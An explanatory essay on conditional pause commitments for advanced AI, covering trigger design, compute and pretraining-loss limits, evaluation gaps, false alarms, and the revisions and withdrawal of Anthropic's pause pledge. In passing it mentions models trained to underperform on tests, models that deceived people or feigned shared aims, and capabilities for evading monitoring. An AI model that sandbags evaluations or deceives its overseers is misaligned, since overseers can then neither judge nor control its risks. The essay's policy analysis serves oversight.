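# Conditional pause commitments for advanced AI: triggers, shutdown powers and compensation agreed in advance

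## What is a conditional pause commitment, and why make one before AI is widely relied on?

A conditional pause commitment is a promise or rule, made in advance, to halt specified AI work if a stated condition occurs. A company can make one about its own models, a legislature can write one into law, and governments can make them to each other. This kind of commitment differs from an unconditional pause, which stops work at once whatever the models can do, and from ordinary regulation, which lets work continue and deals with harms as they appear.

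Advocates want the promise made early because halting AI becomes more disruptive as people come to rely on it. The worry is that the promise will not hold once halting is very disruptive. That problem is much older than AI, and economists worked out most of its logic between the 1950s and the 1980s.

### The parts of a commitment

A complete commitment specifies a trigger, which is the observable condition that should start the pause. It also specifies which activity must stop, who decides that the trigger has occurred, the conditions for resuming, and the penalty for continuing anyway.

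A conditional pause commitment can easily leave out terms such as the penalty for breaking it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies limit themselves by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that companies would adopt "common limits" and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a set standard. The limit is the trigger, training past it is the activity that stops, and meeting the standard is the condition for resuming. Each company would apply the limits to itself and so be its own judge, and Kaplan's summary includes no penalty.

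In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (Amodei, 2026). This is a looser conditional statement, because the trigger is a belief held inside one company and an outsider could not tell whether the company had reached it.

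The economist Thomas Schelling explained why that matters. Suppose someone commits to punish a certain behaviour once it passes a limit, without defining the limit objectively. As Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, points out, when the time comes both sides will want to avoid the unpleasantness, and both will gain from deciding that the limit is still some way off. His advice was to attach commitments to visible deeds, even at the price of some arbitrariness. A vague AI trigger invites the same collusion, since the developer, its customers and any government that uses the model would all be happier to find that nothing had happened. (Companies' if-then commitments, which require stated safeguards once a model has a stated capability, are attempts at a sharper trigger.)

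### What a pause can stop

People use the word "pause" for four different acts, and the costs fall in different places.

| What halts | What can carry on | Who feels it first |
|---|---|---|
| Training of a new model | Research, and all use of existing models | The developer, whose next product comes later |
| Internal use of a finished model | Training, and sales of older models | The developer's researchers, who lose their best tool |
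| Release to customers | Training and internal use | The developer's sales staff, and customers waiting for the model |
| A model already in service | Training and other models | Everyone who has built something on it |

Pausing only releases may let the most worrying work continue. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, happens inside the company before any release. Westover (2026) adds in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that thieves could steal and misuse a company's algorithmic discoveries even if the company released nothing.

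The effect of a pause can depend more on which activity it halts than on how long it lasts. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced two voluntary measures: a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of both. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress. The six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is somewhat low. The comparison is a little unfair, because the wait recurs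 and the training delay happens once. But researchers keep working while a training run is on hold, so a six-week training delay can slow progress very little.

Both measures are forms of what the industry calls pacing, which means limiting the speed of capability gains without halting them. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing in the summer of 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive in a given jurisdiction. One way to pace development is to cap the computing power that companies spend on capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, while every company kept working.

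Some writers accept pacing but reject pausing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position, but that choosing a speed to suit the state of security and resilience might not be. In practice the two overlap. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a short pause on one internal use, adopted as a pacing measure. The scheme Westover criticises is called pacing, but it is a conditional pause commitment, because a company must halt development whenever outside auditors find its safety argument unconvincing.

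### Why a plan that was best when made gets dropped

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but stops being attractive when the time comes to carry it out. The standard account is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). Its simplest example is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. If people do build there, the government's best option is to protect them with costly dams and levees. People expect this, so they build, and the government then protects them. If the government could credibly refuse, no sensible person would move in, and it would never have to decide whether to protect them.

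Let S stand for how well society does, x₁ for what people do in the first period, and π₂ for the government's policy in the second. People choose x₁ partly by guessing π₂. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ treats x₁ as fixed, because by then it is, and so ignores ∂x₁/∂π₂, the effect of the later policy on the earlier behaviour. Ignoring it is harmless only if that effect is zero or if changes in x₁ don't affect S. A government that isn't stupid, short-sighted or corrupt can therefore make the best available choice at each step and still end up with the levees.

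Something similar could happen with a widely used AI model. If hospitals expect that no government would ever switch off a model they depend on, they have little reason to pay for a backup. Once enough hospitals go without one, switching the model off really would be intolerable, and the expectation proves correct. If the government had bound itself beforehand, hospitals would have kept a backup. An early promise can therefore reduce the disruption that keeping it would later cause. This is the stronger part of the case for committing early, and I think it is often overlooked.

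Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that are slow to change and simple enough that any departure is obvious. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate policy rules that take effect only after a two-year delay. They made an exception for emergencies. For AI that exception is wide, because a government that feared a rival's breakthrough would surely call it an emergency.

A penalty, like a slow procedure, can hold a later decision-maker to a plan. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe he will not pay more than $16,000. His word alone proves nothing, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then leave him worse off than walking away, which gives him a real reason to refuse. Schelling also saw that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release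 the buyer. Bets with many people would be harder to undo. Similarly, a penalty that an AI company owes to one regulator could be renegotiated, particularly if the regulator's own government wants the model running.

Schelling also remarks that corporations have a "right" to be sued. This right gives them the power to make a promise, because nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if it couldn't be sued. A company promises less when nobody can enforce its pause pledge, because it remains free to change course, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its own pledge.

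A harder question is whether the earlier decision should prevail over the later one. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, considers people who bind themselves against their own later wishes, such as the traveller who asks for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late movie. Bystanders usually side with the earlier self, such as the one who handed over the car keys while sober. But Schelling admits to a bias when he thinks about people who won't get out of bed, because he writes only when he is awake and the self that might prefer bed "goes unrepresented". People drafting pause commitments today are in much the same position, since others will bear the losses from a halt. A government that later resists the pause may have given in to pressure, or it may have learned that the danger is smaller than its predecessors feared.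 The conditions for resuming, and the choice of who judges them, therefore have to allow for new evidence about the danger without letting a government resume merely because it is under pressure.

### Easy to change while the harms are unknown

The flood plain is simpler than a new technology in one respect, because everyone knows about floods, while the technology's harms are uncertain. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the resulting problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee the need. By the time the need is plain, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become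 evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, and that those same steps make it hard to control.

A conditional commitment is meant to get around this by splitting the decision in two. Lawmakers or companies choose the response early, while they are still free to, and whether it applies depends on what is observed later. This can only partly succeed, because someone also has to write the trigger early, and the ignorance that makes an immediate pause hard to justify also makes it hard to say which observation should start a later one.

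### An illustration in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a decision-maker halts an AI model when the expected harm averted, plus the penalty for breaking a promise to halt, exceeds the cost of halting:

probability of harm × size of harm + penalty > cost of halting

If AI has a 1% chance of causing $1,000bn of harm, and a halt would prevent that harm entirely, halting averts an expected loss of $10bn. A decision-maker who can halt for $5bn will do so without having promised to. If reliance on AI has grown and halting costs $60bn, the decision-maker will halt only if the penalty for not halting is above $50bn. Without a penalty, the chance of harm would have to exceed 6% before the decision-maker would halt.

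But if $60bn is the true cost to everyone and $10bn the true benefit, the halt wastes $50bn in expectation. A promise that forces a halt may still be worth making in three cases. First, the $60bn may be the developer's private loss, much of which rivals would gain. Second, the developer may bear only part of the harm. If a tenth of it would fall on the company, the averted loss in its own accounts is $1bn, and even the $5bn halt needs a penalty above $4bn. Third, the promise may have already made halting less expensive, as in the flood plain. If users who expected the halt had kept backups, and halting therefore cost $8bn, the decision-maker would halt with no penalty. Where none of this applies, and the 1% is an honest estimate, the commitment is a bad one.

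A halt would already be expensive. More than a billion people use AI. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 raised about $81bn, and the Associated Press reported that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. A 3.4% fall in that value would cost the shareholders of this one developer $60bn, not counting any losses to customers. AI companies also use their own models to write code and to make their chips run more efficiently.

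Even so, small delays look affordable. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its 14-day wait and six-week training delay. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and neither measure took a product away from users.

### Pausing now or pausing on a trigger

The argument over timing goes back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did so.

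Others who worried about the same dangers argued that year for a conditional pause instead. A developer would stop when its model passed, say, most of a set of tests of whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help, and would resume once it could show that the risk was under control. They expected that by then safety researchers would have stronger models to study, and that evidence of danger would be clearer, so support for a pause would be stronger and the pause would probably last longer. A rule against building very dangerous systems would also be easier to pass, because nobody would have to give up what they were already doing. These advocates conceded that an unconditional pause is simpler to explain and harder to game.

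Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further and argues that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any real extent. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers learn a great deal from current models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei runs one of the companies that would have had to stop, but that does not undermine his point about learning. The point also complicates the calculation above, because the benefit of a halt grows along with its cost.

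Some supporters of an early pause grant most of this. They never expected a pause of a few months in 2023 to yield much research. They wanted it because it would have made later pauses more likely, and they fear that political feasibility, once lost, may not return. Critics usually reply that there was hardly any political will in 2023 either, which can't be tested now. But both sides conflate when to pause with when to promise a pause. Someone who thinks a halt in 2023 would have been pointless can still believe that 2023 was an easy time to write the rule for a later one.

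Waiting for a trigger is also risky. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. Algorithms keep improving during a pause on training, so when one company's model fails a test, other companies may be close behind. Developers could set the trigger well short of the danger, but if the margin is wide enough, it becomes hard to explain why the trigger has not already fired, and the case for a conditional pause becomes a case for an immediate one. Lifland now wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

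The harm from a mistaken pause depends partly on whether work would start again. The forum writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause probably means an AI winter, because investment depends on momentum and markets are easily frightened. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the risk of a very long stop low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. These arguments partly address different risks, since investors could abandon the field for a decade without anyone forgetting it. Wolajacy doubts that future decision-makers would restart work, while advocates of commitments doubt that they would stop it. A commitment that states its conditions for resuming as exactly as its trigger would partly address both fears, because investors could then judge what they were waiting for.

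## What should trigger a pause, and can it be measured in time?

Most of the safety frameworks that AI companies published in 2023 and 2024 use a dangerous capability as the trigger. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023, and his paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains how such a trigger would work by following one example from the threat to the tests.

### One commitment, from threat to test

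The threat in the example is that an AI model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, which would let many more people make them. Karnofsky then defines a tripwire capability, an ability that makes strong safeguards necessary. In this example, a model has the tripwire capability if it can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

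A developer with such a model must meet two conditions. It may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop even a determined user from getting that advice. It must also store the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy, so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. Publishing the weights would break this second condition. Either safeguard alone would achieve little, because users can often talk a model out of its refusals and a thief with the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. It therefore has to stop before building such a model, which Karnofsky thinks probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear.

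The most informative test would give the model and some basic equipment to determined people without expertise, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model, but nobody can run that test. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty using a harmless pathogen, though this is slow and expensive. Or a human expert could play the part of the AI and answer participants' questions over Slack, and researchers could later put the same questions to a real model. In 2024 testers mostly used much simpler tests, such as sets of questions on biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is very unlikely to manage the real task, but a good result doesn't confirm a danger, because the model may still be far from managing it.

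Karnofsky proposes a "buffer", in which the safeguards become due when tests suggest that the capability is near, before there is proof that it has arrived. The buffer also has to allow for testing mistakes. A model may score too low because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or too high because it memorised similar tasks in training.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes tripwires for threats that have a substantial chance of causing more than $10bn of damage, or a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100bn, and whose safeguards would be hard to build. Six candidates meet these criteria. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one is far cheaper mass persuasion, and one is the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Karnofsky pairs the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest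 tests that are practical to run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passes one, no practical test is left that could show it is safe, and Karnofsky thinks developers should then arguably assume a strong possibility that it has the capability.

### Six kinds of trigger

A dangerous capability is only one possible trigger. The alternatives differ mainly in who can observe them and how much warning they give.

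| Trigger | Who can observe it | How early it fires | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | The developer, and outside testers with access | Before release, if testing starts in time | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to underperform |
| Incident | Victims, though sometimes only the developer | After something has gone wrong | Leave it unreported, or call it something else |
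| Training compute | The developer, and partly its data-centre suppliers | Before training starts | Get more capability from each operation |
| Pretraining loss | The developer, unless auditors run the measurement | During training | Change the data or text format so that the number looks worse |
| Speed of AI-led research | The developer | Before the next generation of models, if the estimate is prompt | Choose a flattering definition, or withhold evidence |
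| Judged level of risk | Whoever sees the evidence | Whenever the judges are convinced | Control what the judges see |

Incidents are the easiest trigger to explain to the public, and for some harms they come early enough to limit the damage. Karnofsky gives the example of AI-assisted fraud, where the first cases might lead banks to improve their detection before losses grew very large. Waiting for an incident fails for a biological weapon, because the first incident could be the catastrophe. Anyone writing a legal definition of an incident would also have to decide whether a near miss counts.

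Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, gives the earliest warning because a developer has to plan it in advance. But it is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Outside estimates had generally been higher. A pause on training above 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed most of these models, while a regulator relying on outside estimates might have halted some that were under the limit.

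### The exchange over pretraining loss

Pachocki set out his common limits on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and he published OpenAI's own loss figures with them, although these would show competitors where the company stood. Loss is a simple quantity. A model reads a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

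loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity". With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The link between these losses and abilities is known only in hindsight, which makes it harder to use them as limits set in advance. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody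 on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

The figures also show how quickly a margin can shrink. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Suppose developers had agreed on a limit of 0.70 when the best model stood at 0.76. At the earlier rate they would have had about two years and nine months to prepare for it, and at the later rate less than five months. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI took its measurements produced the bend. Thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test data are few.)

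Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His first is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which rewards teach it to solve problems and write code. To show this he set losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates his examples:

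| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | as above | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | as above | 140 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. A loss threshold between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. According to Kaplan, loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum. A low loss is therefore a reason to worry, but a high loss doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities. Thezvi reads OpenAI's graph similarly. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so the arrival of reasoning models would not have set off a trigger based on loss alone.

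The second drawback is that developers could game the measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, Kaplan thinks a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives probability zero to any token containing a Z, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test data makes its loss infinite. Such a model could surely still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but subtler ones would be harder to judge, and an innocent change, such as dividing text into tokens differently, could look like a trick.

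The third drawback is that if a limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

This is a good case against using loss alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and had himself acknowledged that loss ignores advances outside pretraining. According to Larsen and colleagues, he also cautioned that companies' figures are hard to compare, that a loss figure does not translate into any particular danger, and that nobody knows how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix the comparison problem fairly easily with a shared test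 set. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods without using them, so that a company that broke the limit, or a thief, could catch up very quickly. On balance they favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, though Pachocki did not name one.

Instead of a single cap, Kaplan wants to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. He wants the measurements checked by embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. These measures are closer to the dangers, but two of them require a finished model, whereas a developer can read the loss during training. A sensible scheme might start the slower tests if the loss is unexpectedly low, and halt further training only on the basis of the test results.

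### Measuring how fast AI speeds up AI research

The speed of AI-led research matters because of recursive self-improvement, but few people outside a company can observe it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

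The share of the work that AI leads does not measure how much faster research is going, though. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The speedup could be larger if Claude also helps with work that people lead, or does work that nobody would otherwise have done. The share could also rise without any gain in speed, if researchers handed over tasks that were not holding them up. A trigger such as "AI leads half of our research" would therefore be rather hard to interpret, although it is simple to state.

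Estimates of the speed-up have been contentious. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so if a pause had depended on the difference, Anthropic's choice of wording would have determined whether it happened.

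METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. METR had unusually good access, and it reported this possible crossing just over 16 weeks after 15 July. Even if the commitment had required a pause on internal use, Anthropic's researchers could have used the models throughout that time.

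The public has even less information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators share their highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, and perhaps a safety concern too, since methods that speed up research would also help rivals go faster. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR. The headline that reached newspapers, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That figure compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace and doesn't isolate the speed-up due to AI.

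An earlier review shows how weak the evidence can be. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, but METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field in the months since its release. Such evidence is useful, but it comes too late to prevent a release.

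### When the tests run out

A trigger based on evaluators' judgment of the risk doesn't depend on any single number, because evaluators can weigh everything they know, but they may not know enough. In October 2026 METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. However, METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If evaluators' methods can't detect a high risk, a promise to pause when they judge the risk to be high might never take effect, however dangerous the models became.

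Developers are also becoming less able to offer reassurance by showing that a model's capabilities are limited. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce published research. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. METR's own test of long tasks put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that developers' safety frameworks used to rely on low scores as proof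 that a model was below a danger threshold, but few tests still produce low scores.

Models may improve faster than harder tests can be built. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on Anthropic's capability index in February 2026, and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that a gain of that size had previously taken about six months. An eight-point buffer expected to give six months of warning would have given only two. It is also unclear how much the trend has changed. The index has since been rising either 1.9 or 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which model Anthropic takes as the turning point.

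### What false alarms do to the willingness to halt

Even a good test produces many false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of new models are dangerous and that a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

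Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32%) are correct. The test is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 32%, and a clean result lowers it to 0.6%. But if a developer halted at every alarm, about two-thirds of the halts would be for safe models.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a halt costs. Suppose a dangerous model left running has a 10% chance of causing $1,000bn of harm, an expected loss of $100bn. After an alarm, the expected loss is 32% of that, or $32bn. This justifies a halt costing $5bn but not one costing $60bn, the two costs in the earlier example. The test and the danger are the same in both cases, so a more expensive halt requires stronger evidence, even if everyone involved is honest.

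Experience may further weaken the resolve to pause. When a developer halts a model and nothing bad happens, the model may have been safe or the halt may have prevented harm, and people who lost money will tend to believe the model was safe. Setting the trigger earlier to widen the safety margin makes this worse, because it usually flags more safe models.

A second test with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first test's, would flag about 40 of the 45 dangerous models and 10 of the 95 safe ones. When both tests raise an alarm, the model would then be dangerous 81% of the time, and the expected loss of $81bn would justify even the $60bn halt. But requiring both alarms lets through almost a fifth of the dangerous models, up from a tenth with one test. Two tests that share a weakness, such as poor prompting, will also tend to make the same mistakes.

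The arithmetic supports halting in stages. The first alarm could start a short hold on release or internal use, which is fairly cheap, and only a second alarm could justify switching off a model already in service. Google DeepMind's framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, similarly allowed the company either to put work on hold or to run more precise early-warning tests. False alarms would make up a smaller share of all alarms as dangerous models became more common. If half of all new models were dangerous, 90% of the single test's alarms would be correct.

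### Do thresholds move once models cross them?

Some critics think a better test would change little, because companies will redraw any threshold their models cross. They argue that a careful person writing a pause commitment in 2020 might plausibly have chosen as a trigger an AI model that deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come very close, and development continued. The critics conclude that companies should act as if they had made that commitment and pause development until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They would also treat a borderline result as crossing the threshold.

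One reply is that people in 2020 probably imagined deception by a powerful system, while the first clear examples came from models too weak to do much harm with it. It is also easy in hindsight to choose a trigger that has already been met. Karnofsky described tripwires as educated guesses that developers would refine over time, and a threshold that nobody is allowed to correct would cause pointless halts.

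This explains why some thresholds should move, but not why a company should be free to move one that its model has just crossed. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, as Anthropic did, and it has the strongest reason to do so just after a bad result. Commitments could still allow for learning if, for example, a looser threshold applied only to models that the company had not yet begun to train, and only after it had published its reasons. A model that crossed the old threshold would still trigger the old response. The July models at Anthropic point to a further problem. Nobody needs to move a threshold that is vague enough for the company and its reviewer to disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

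### Turning a test result into a decision

Critics also object that nobody has worked out how to connect an evaluation to a government's decision. They say if-then commitments took up much of the AI safety field's effort in 2024 and 2025 without producing a law under which a specified test result triggers a specified action. They think training compute is the only threshold that ever had much chance of becoming a basis for policy. That would be awkward, because compute now tracks capability only loosely.

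Defenders of these frameworks point to California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both draw on the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards to the results. They add that campaigns for an immediate pause have achieved less. This defence has some merit, and the frameworks have changed what companies test for. But both documents largely let developers write their own thresholds, so the critics are right about the missing link.

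A legislature could supply it by naming the test, who runs it, and what happens by default after a bad result, such as a hold on release until a second evaluator repeats the test. It would have to update the test each time models outgrew it, which in 2026 could mean within months. A technical agency could keep up more easily if the statute let it choose the test, but it would face the same pressure to move the threshold as the companies do.

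## What happened when AI companies promised to pause?

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, and pledged to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the pledge on 24 February 2026, before any model had clearly triggered it. Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training runs, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release, mostly without an earlier promise requiring it.

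### The pledge and its first revisions

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which grew stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the company's old description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic had measures in place that kept the risk acceptable.

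Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, which the company soon widened. In 2023 it could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it could do so if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, but as Williams and Freund point out, it made every commitment in the policy conditional.

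The October 2024 version also relaxed the rules on testing. In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin in the policy. The new version doubled the interval between tests to six months and removed the fixed margin. Anthropic had decent reasons, since rushing made the tests worse and nobody could predict such margins reliably. But the revision also showed that the company could easily change the policy to match its practice.

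The policy's first real test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model was of little use to someone trying to build a chemical or biological weapon. It therefore switched on the third level of safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic (2026) says that it managed this alone and at reasonable cost, and that the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers. It did not need to pause, but that month it also narrowed the security standard it had to meet, dropping the requirement to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by writing prompts that got past its refusals than through theft.

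### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

The next levels would have been far harder to meet. Anthropic cites a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a US research institute. RAND says that meeting its strictest standard, which aims to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. People at Anthropic who defend the rewrite add that the company saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. They thought it could meet the old policy's security requirements in that time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

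Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alarm governments and other developers into acting. Its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and its results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Meanwhile, US policy had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

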